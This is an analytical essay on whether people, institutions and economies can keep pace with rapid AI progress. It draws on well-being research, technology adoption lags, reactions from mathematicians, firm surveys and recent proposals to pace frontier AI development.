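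The studies disagree about whether widowhood and divorce have lasting effects on well-being, but they agree that unemployment does. One study, described in *A Summary of Current Findings on Quality of Life Domains*, found no long-term effect of widowhood or divorce, but found that unemployment still lowered well-being after five years. In research quoted in *Were COVID and the Great Recession well-being reducing?*, people had not fully adapted to unemployment or severe disability "even after many years". This matters for Altman's forecast that whole classes of jobs will disappear, because losing a job is one of the changes people get used to least.

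Even when people adapt emotionally, they tend to take years. In German data that Lucas analysed, the effect of marriage on life satisfaction faded after about two years, and widowed people took about seven to return to roughly their earlier level. If the time horizon of AI systems keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will grow about a hundredfold in two years.

New changes may therefore arrive before people have recovered from the last one. A simple model shows what could follow. Suppose that each change adds one unit of strain and that half of a person's strain wears off every year. If the changes keep coming at regular intervals, the strain settles into a pattern with these peaks:

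| Time between changes | Strain just after each change |
|---|---|
| 4 years | 1.1 |
| 1 year | 2.0 |
| 3 months | 6.3 |
| 1 month | 17.8 |

People in this model eventually recover from any single change, but their strain grows without limit as the intervals shrink towards zero. Toffler could therefore be right about rapid change even if the happiness researchers are right about single events.

The model assumes that every change is equally stressful, and the evidence on that is mixed. The bereavement study, which used 15 years of Australian data, found that repeated losses wear people down. Luhmann and Michael Eid found in German data that people were less satisfied with each further period of unemployment but took a second divorce better than their first, so practice seems to help with only some changes. Nobody has measured how much strain a typical new technology causes or how fast it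 wears off.

Kevin Kelly thinks people living through a great transition hardly feel it. In his essay in The Technium, he imagines cavemen round a fire, one of them suddenly noticing that they are all talking. The scene is a joke because language must have developed too gradually for any speaker to notice. Kelly expects life over the next century to "appear to be ordinary", and thinks people will recognise the transition only afterwards.

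That may well be true of changes that take many generations, but if a change takes only a few years, the same people live through all of it and can compare the end with the beginning. Kelly also allows for things to "speed up" noticeably, but says this will only hide the real change. It is hard to imagine any experience that would count against this claim.

### Using AI and feeling at ease with it

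People can learn to use a technology without understanding it, and they can use and understand it without feeling settled with it. They have learned to use AI much faster than they have come to understand it or feel settled with it. The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming found that 39 per cent of Americans aged 18 to 64 had used generative AI by August 2024, less than two years after ChatGPT appeared. The internet had reached about 20 per cent two years after it opened to commercial traffic.

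The comparison overstates how much faster people have become at adapting. Internet users in the 1990s often had to buy a computer and a modem first, while ChatGPT runs on phones that people already owned and takes instructions in ordinary language. (Firms take much longer, because they have to reorganise work as well as open an app.)

Trying AI is also different from relying on it. In November 2026 Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital published a survey of young people in 16 countries. It covered 15,925 people aged 15 to 22, according to Век's *Исследование* (2026). Gault reports in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (2026) that 82 per cent had used AI to look up information, 68 per cent had asked it for advice, and 33 per cent had used it as a companion.

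Daily use was much less common, at almost 40 per cent in Brazil, about 35 per cent in Japan and Italy, and only 20 per cent in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom. In those last three countries, nearly half of the young people had used AI no more than a few times in the past month. A limit on how fast humans can adapt cannot explain why young Brazilians are about twice as likely as young Americans to use AI daily, so money, language, schools or attitudes must matter too.

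People's feelings about AI don't depend only on whether they use it. In October 2024 the Pew Research Center surveyed about 5,300 American workers and found that 52 per cent were worried about the future use of AI at work, 36 per cent felt hopeful and 33 per cent felt overwhelmed. Only about one in six said that AI did any of their work, so many of the worried workers must have used it little or not at all in their jobs. They were reacting to what they expected or had heard, and attention to AI can grow faster than its abilities, as Pedersen's count of papers suggested. The survey is two years old, and AI systems have since become far more capable.

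Researchers have studied strain from office technology, or "technostress", since the 1980s. In 2007 Monideepa Tarafdar and colleagues divided it into five parts: having too much to do, being always reachable, finding systems too complex, fearing for one's job, and facing constant changes and upgrades. Only the last is about the pace of change. In their survey of 233 people, those who reported more technostress also reported that technology did less for their productivity. Surveys like this cannot show whether strain lowers productivity or whether people who struggle with their work find its tools more stressful.

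Some people become comfortable with AI very quickly. Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on 'The Rise of AI Companions'* (2026) found that 27 per cent of American adult internet users make significant emotional or social use of AI. Crossmap News' *Global study finds a third of young people have an AI companion* (2026) describes a survey of 11 countries by the Christian youth organisation Young Life. More than a third of young people had an AI companion, and most of those who did found it easier to confide in than some of their friends or relatives.

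Whether this counts as successful adaptation is unclear. In the Gallup study, young people who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness, but the researchers could not tell whether loneliness led them to AI, AI made them lonelier, or something else explained both. About 93 per cent of the whole sample had at least one strong in-person friendship. *New youth study points beyond phones in New York's mental health debate* (2026), an article on an international youth study published the same week, reports that well-being was more closely linked to safety at home, family finances and supportive relationships than to online habits. Technology seems to be one of several influences on how settled young people feel, and not the strongest.

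### When results arrive faster than understanding

People have never understood most of the technology they use. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets. People lowered their ratings after trying to explain how the devices work. This ignorance does little harm as long as experts understand the devices, but in mathematics AI has begun to produce results faster than experts can absorb them.

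On 11 September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026). A week earlier, AI had settled one of the biggest open problems in mathematics, as Howlett reported in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion*. The medallists accepted that AI systems can now solve major problems in many fields of mathematics, but they objected to AI companies using such problems as a benchmark, because solving them is only "a tool and proxy" for understanding.

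When a person solved a famous problem, the proof usually contained new ideas. Other mathematicians then discussed and simplified them in talks and papers, until students could learn them from a textbook. The medallists wrote that these processes "invariably take time". AI companies often rush to announce solutions before anyone has isolated the new ideas or credited the earlier work behind them. The medallists fear that the ideas in these solutions will never come fully alive unless mathematicians are willing to develop them and connect them to the rest of the subject.

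The declaration gathered more than 7,000 signatures within a week, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026). In one of the responses on that site, Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, predicts that the objections "will not age well". He agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but argues that the meaning of understanding has changed before. His examples include computer-assisted proofs and the classification of finite simple groups, a catalogue of the building blocks of symmetry. Its proof runs to thousands of pages, more than any one person can fully absorb. A whole community might interpret an AI system's proof in the same way.

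Nguyen is right that the delay is not new, but his example also shows how long it can be. Mathematicians announced the classification of finite simple groups in the early 1980s, then found a gap that took until 2004 to fill. Even Grigori Perelman's much shorter proof of the Poincaré conjecture, posted in 2002 and 2003, took several teams of experts until 2006 to check.

A delay of a few years is manageable if results arrive slowly. Suppose mathematicians can digest ten major results a year, and the number of new ones doubles each year, from five in the first year to 80 in the fifth. There is no backlog for the first two years, but by the end of the fifth there are 110 undigested results, which is 11 years of work.

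AI could also help people digest results by explaining them more clearly and answering questions, and the medallists acknowledge that it could speed up genuine understanding. Computer programs can already check proofs written in a formal language, so mathematicians need not wait years to know whether such a proof is correct. But a proof can pass this check without anyone understanding why the result is true, and people still need time to follow even a better explanation.

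The declaration is also evidence against Kelly's view. These mathematicians noticed a transition while living through it, and wrote that it had happened "over the last few months". They also responded quickly, drafting the text in about a week, whereas the understanding they want to protect takes years to develop.

### Is there a fixed limit?

No study has found a fixed limit to the pace of change that people can cope with. If there were one, illness or confusion would rise sharply in most people above a certain pace. The research on life changes found no such threshold. It found a weak average effect, and many people with very high life-change scores stayed well.

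Psychologists have found that adults read English at about 240 words a minute on average, and that most people can keep only about four separate items in mind at once. New technology has not raised either figure much, so Toffler was right that people can take in only so much information in a given time.

These limits do not set a maximum pace for technology, because people do not have to take in every change themselves. They can ignore most inventions, divide the learning among specialists or hand the work to a machine. All three reduce the load on each person, but handing work to a machine also reduces what people collectively understand. If mathematicians read only a tenth of the new proofs and trust a computer for the rest, mathematics can advance ten times as fast as they can read, but they will not know why most of its new results are true.

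## How fast do institutions and economies adapt, and does that slow technology down?

Institutions usually adapt more slowly than individuals. A person can start using a chatbot in an afternoon, but a company may need years to reorganise its work around one, and a legislature may take longer still to change the law. The American sociologist William Ogburn called this delay "cultural lag" in his book *Social Change* (1922). He distinguished material culture, such as machines and buildings, from "adaptive" culture, the customs, laws and beliefs that people adjust to fit it. Material culture usually changes first, and problems accumulate until adaptive culture catches up.

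Ogburn's best-known example was accidents at work. Under the old common law, injured workers had to sue their employers and prove that the employer was at fault. By about 1870, powerful machines were injuring many Americans in accidents that were nobody's fault in particular, but most states passed compensation laws only after 1910. Germany had introduced compulsory accident insurance in 1884, so societies could adjust in much less than forty years. Opposition caused part of the American delay. In 1911, New York's highest court struck down the state's first compulsory law.

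Measuring a cultural lag requires knowing what the adjusted law or custom would look like. That is fairly clear for laws on factory accidents, but people disagree about what a well-adjusted school or copyright law would be. Economists have mostly measured how long people take to adopt a new technology and benefit from it, which is simpler.

### Factories built around one engine

The economic historian Paul David studied this delay in the adoption of electricity. Light bulbs were available by 1879, and New York and London had power stations soon afterwards. Yet around 1900 only 3 per cent of American homes had electric light, and electric motors supplied less than 5 per cent of the mechanical power in factories, according to *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, an article written after David's death.

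An article on the history website HNN summarises his explanation. A steam-powered factory had one huge engine, which drove every machine through belts running at the same speed. Owners stacked the floors around the engine and arranged the work to suit the belts. Many of the first to electrify replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor but kept the belts, so they gained little.

The large gains from electrifying factories came when each machine had its own motor. Owners could then arrange the machines on a single floor in the order of the work, and stop one without stopping the others. But this required a new building and new working habits, and an owner whose steam factory still ran well had little reason to tear it down. Electric motors did not supply half of factory power until around 1920, about forty years after the first power stations.

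David was writing about computers as much as electricity. Economists in the late 1980s were puzzled that computers seemed to be everywhere but had hardly raised productivity. David (1989), in *Computer And Dynamo*, urged them to consider a longer period. American productivity growth roughly doubled between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s, which supported his argument. It then slowed again, so the comparison with electricity was a better guide to the delay than to how long the gains would last.

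### Have the lags become shorter?

*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) estimated the time between a technology's invention and its adoption in a country, known as the adoption lag, for 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. The average lag was 45 years, but lags varied widely. In the paper's 2008 draft, which put the average at 47 years, differences between technologies explained 54 per cent of the variation and differences between countries explained 18 per cent. The speed of adoption therefore seems to depend more on what a technology requires than on which country is adopting it.

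Newer technologies spread faster, and this trend began long before computers. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a working paper by Fink, Menéndez and Raffo for the World Intellectual Property Organization, extended the method to 31 technologies, including recent digital ones. The average lag was 50 years for pre-1950 technologies and 15 years for post-2000 ones.

Part of that fall comes from how the lags are measured. Countries that will take fifty years to adopt a technology invented in 2005 have not adopted it yet, so they are missing from the average. Suppose lags had always been spread evenly between zero and 100 years, with an average of 50. Anyone who measured them twenty years after an invention would see only the lags shorter than twenty years, and would get an average of 10. But some of the fall is real, since the internet reached almost every country within about a decade of opening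 to commercial traffic.

A country can also adopt a technology soon after its invention but use it little. Comin and Mestieri (2013), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why has Income Diverged?*, found that poor countries had been catching up with rich ones in how soon they adopted technologies, but falling further behind in how widely they used them. Fink and colleagues estimate that developing economies use technologies 53 per cent as intensively as advanced ones, although the gap shows signs of narrowing for post-2000 technologies.

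These studies show that new technologies arrive sooner than they used to, but not that institutions adjust to them sooner. None of them measures how long firms take to reorganise, which was the slow part in the factories David studied.

### Delay without slower growth

A lag in adoption does not by itself slow a technology down. Suppose the best available technology has level A(t) at time t, and everyone uses what was best L years ago. The technology in use then has level A(t − L), the same curve moved L years to the right. If A grows exponentially with a doubling time T, the technology in use grows just as fast but is always behind by a factor of 2^(L/T).

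| Doubling time of the best technology | How far behind with a 5-year lag | How far behind with a 15-year lag |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 1.4 times | 2.8 times |
| 5 years | 2 times | 8 times |
| 2 years | 5.7 times | 181 times |
| 1 year | 32 times | 32,768 times |

The gap can become enormous while the lag stays the same. Users can avoid some of the gap by skipping generations of technology, as many people in Africa did when they bought mobile phones without ever having had a landline.

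The lag slows A itself only if developers need something from users, such as sales revenue or information about what goes wrong in practice, before they can take the next step.

### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that AI will follow the older pattern. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" does not mean unimportant. They reject treating AI as something like a separate species that will transform the world by itself.

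Narayanan's slides, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, divide the spread of AI into four stages. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model, and companies turn it into products, such as an AI code editor. The third stage is early adoption, when individuals build simple apps with these products, and the last is adaptation. A better model directly speeds up only the first stage, so a rising test score is weak evidence of how useful products are or how soon a hospital will change its procedures.

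In November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan announced a research organisation called STABL in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly and call the technology transformative, but they think "the speed of human and organizational change" will limit its effects on society more than capabilities will.

Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. Some people expect superintelligent AI to cure nearly all diseases quickly, and others reply that clinical trials take years no matter who designs the drug. Kapoor and colleagues think this reply is correct but incomplete, so they also ask what prevents more testing by computer simulation and how regulators could change their procedures. In their view, the pace of progress depends on institutions that people can change.

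### A century of technology in ten years

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by the philosopher William MacAskill and the researcher Fin Moorhouse, starts from the opposite concern, that technology will advance faster than institutions can adapt. In its thought experiment, everything invented between 1925 and 2025 arrives within ten years. People would have walked on the Moon in 1929. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that a decision within 24 hours would probably have been quite different and much riskier.

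If everything sped up equally, the same history would happen faster. But if technology sped up, people would still think, argue and learn at the old speed. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to living through the last century at its normal pace while being awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Institutions also have fixed schedules. In 2020, American regulators held a key meeting on the first covid vaccine almost a month after the trial results, possibly because they have to announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead.

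MacAskill and Moorhouse think a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not once AI can do almost all the thinking that research requires. They apply the equation from the models of AI research to technology in the whole economy, with λ (for duplicated effort) at 0.75 and β (for ideas getting harder to find) at 2.4. For progress to be ten times as fast, research effort first has to rise by a factor of 10^(1/0.75), or about 21.5. Ideas then get harder to find ten times as fast, so effort also has to grow by 40 per cent a year, which multiplies it by another 29 over the decade. By the end of the decade, research effort has to be about 620 times its starting level.

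Human research effort grows by about 4 per cent a year, so people alone would need more than 160 years to achieve such an increase. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative scenario, AI research effort grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold in a decade. They accept that the need for experiments and equipment would slow research, but a large margin remains even after allowing another factor of ten for this.

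That allowance may be too small if some experiments are indispensable, as they may be in AI research. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that AI could design better experiments, reuse old data and simulate much of the rest, and that mathematics and computer science could advance quickly even if medicine did not. But the century of progress in their thought experiment included penicillin and the atomic bomb, so a century's worth of progress in mathematics alone would not match it.

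Even the aggressive version does not lead to a literal singularity. With these values λ/β is about 0.3, below the threshold of 1, so better technology does not produce enough further research to keep accelerating progress. The speed-up comes from the assumed growth in AI research effort. If that growth is steady, technology ends up growing exponentially at a faster rate.

### Can AI advance without wide use?

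Both sides expect AI to improve quickly and institutions to respond slowly. Kapoor and colleagues expect the slow response to delay AI's effects, which can give people time to adjust, while MacAskill and Moorhouse expect institutions to face a series of dangerous decisions without enough time to make them well.

Which is more likely depends largely on whether AI can keep advancing in laboratories without being widely adopted elsewhere. If it can, AI could become far more capable while most firms are still deciding whether to adopt an earlier version.

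Kapoor and colleagues doubt that laboratories can manage by themselves. They see a growing gap between how well AI does on tasks with easily checked answers and how well it does on open-ended ones. In their first tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers "unambiguously" rejected the papers by the best AI agents. If progress depends on open-ended research, people still have to do it. However, a company can speed up its own research with systems that write code and run experiments, even if those systems can't write a publishable paper. The tests also covered only one generation of systems, and Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat them regularly.

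AI has already advanced in at least one field, mathematics, without wide adoption. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026), by Carollo, Crane and colleagues, economists at the US Federal Reserve, concludes that most American firms use AI either not very intensively or not at all. Yet AI has solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the flow of fluids that had defeated mathematicians for generations, and the paper gives its resolution as an example of AI speeding up research.

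### Small effects on the economy so far

The economist Jason Furman estimated in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026) that building data centres had raised American output by only about 0.3 per cent. He used a model of the economy that the Federal Reserve uses. Spending on data centres and their equipment had risen above its earlier trend by 1.3 per cent of GDP, but about one percentage point of that went on imported equipment, which doesn't count towards American output. Adding the effect of the stock market boom brings the total to about 0.6 per cent.

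This figure measures the effect of extra spending and leaves out any productivity gains from AI, so it is not an estimate of how useful AI is. A country that built its own chips would get a much larger figure even if nobody ever used the data centres. Furman sees early signs of higher productivity but calls them "debatable and not large".

Surveys of firms give better evidence about adaptation. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia. It found that 69 per cent of their firms used AI, but nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. The executives themselves used AI for an average of only an hour and a half a week.

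The US Census Bureau, which also surveys very small businesses, finds lower rates of use. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that in September 2023, 3.7 per cent of firms had used AI in the previous two weeks, and by late 2025 about 10 per cent had. The figure then rose to about 18 per cent when the Bureau asked a broader question. By October 2026, the rate was 40.7 per cent among firms with at least 250 employees and 23.8 per cent among those with 20 to 49, according to *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026).

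These figures fit the normal-technology view well. AI has reached firms much faster than electric motors reached factories, but it has hardly changed what firms produce, as one would expect if reorganisation is the slow part. The figures do not count against MacAskill and Moorhouse's view, because their decade begins only when AI can match human researchers.

AI laboratories do not seem to have had to wait for other firms to adapt. The length of the tasks AI can complete kept doubling every few months while most executives saw no effect on their business. Investors largely paid for this progress in advance. Data centres and their equipment now cost about $840 billion a year, and seven companies account for about two-fifths of the rise in the value of American public companies since ChatGPT appeared.

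A loss of funding is also the most likely way for slow adoption to slow AI down. Investors expect customers to pay eventually, and if firms take as long to reorganise as factory owners did, many investors will stop funding AI before that happens. Executives in the survey by Yotzov and colleagues expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three years. That would be a good gain for an ordinary technology, but it may be too small to justify the spending on AI.

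### More flaws than fixes

Software security shows how AI can speed up one half of a job, finding flaws, while the other half, fixing them, lags behind. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gives selected organisations a model that is unusually good at finding software flaws. In November 2026, *Infosecurity Magazine* reported on a critical review of the project's public ledger by the security firm VulnCheck. The review counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, so only about 4 per cent of the total were on record as fixed.

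The true share is probably higher, since some fixes may not have been recorded in the ledger yet. But finding a flaw takes only a model and some computing power, while fixing it requires a maintainer, often a volunteer, to understand the report, change the program without breaking it, and persuade users to install the new version. As with the weaknesses in encryption, slow repairs make the technology riskier without slowing it down.

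Organisations with more resources have adapted faster. Krebs on Security reported in October 2026 that Microsoft had fixed more than 1,400 flaws that month, more than in any previous full year. The lag therefore depends partly on staff, money and tools. AI can shorten it by helping to write and test fixes, though users still have to install them.

### A six-week delay

On 30 November, Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to its chief executive, Dario Amodei. In a passage quoted by StanislavKrym (2026) in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, Amodei explained that the company wanted more time to protect the model against theft and improve its alignment, and that no incident had prompted the decision.

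Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*, modeled how long the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports a median of only two to three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low.

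Both assessments can be right, since a company can lose ground to its rivals without much affecting when the technology arrives. Anthropic also continued its other research during the pause, so the training run that starts in January can use the methods it improved in that time. One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether the pause simply fell in a natural gap between training runs, and outsiders cannot easily check whether it did.

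Waiting periods would have a larger effect, because they would apply to every new model. The table gives the group's median estimates for two such periods, assuming that developers keep to them the whole time AI is taking over AI research.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days before using a new model for capabilities research | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
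| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

Anthropic has adopted the 14-day wait as an experiment, and Amodei recommends the longer one as a legal requirement. The group's forecasts have changed too much for a difference of a few days to be reliable. The comparison between the measures is more reliable, and it shows that a wait in every cycle delays AI more than a single postponement does.

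In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wants developers to "slow down enough to navigate it safely" but considers a full stop infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. Lifland's group would pause AI research as soon as possible and negotiate with China, because it thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years, much longer than the American lead.

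Both plans depend on slow institutions. Congress would have to pass a law on waiting periods before AI takes over the research the law is meant to regulate. Lifland and his colleagues expect AI to be capable of taking over that research in 2027.
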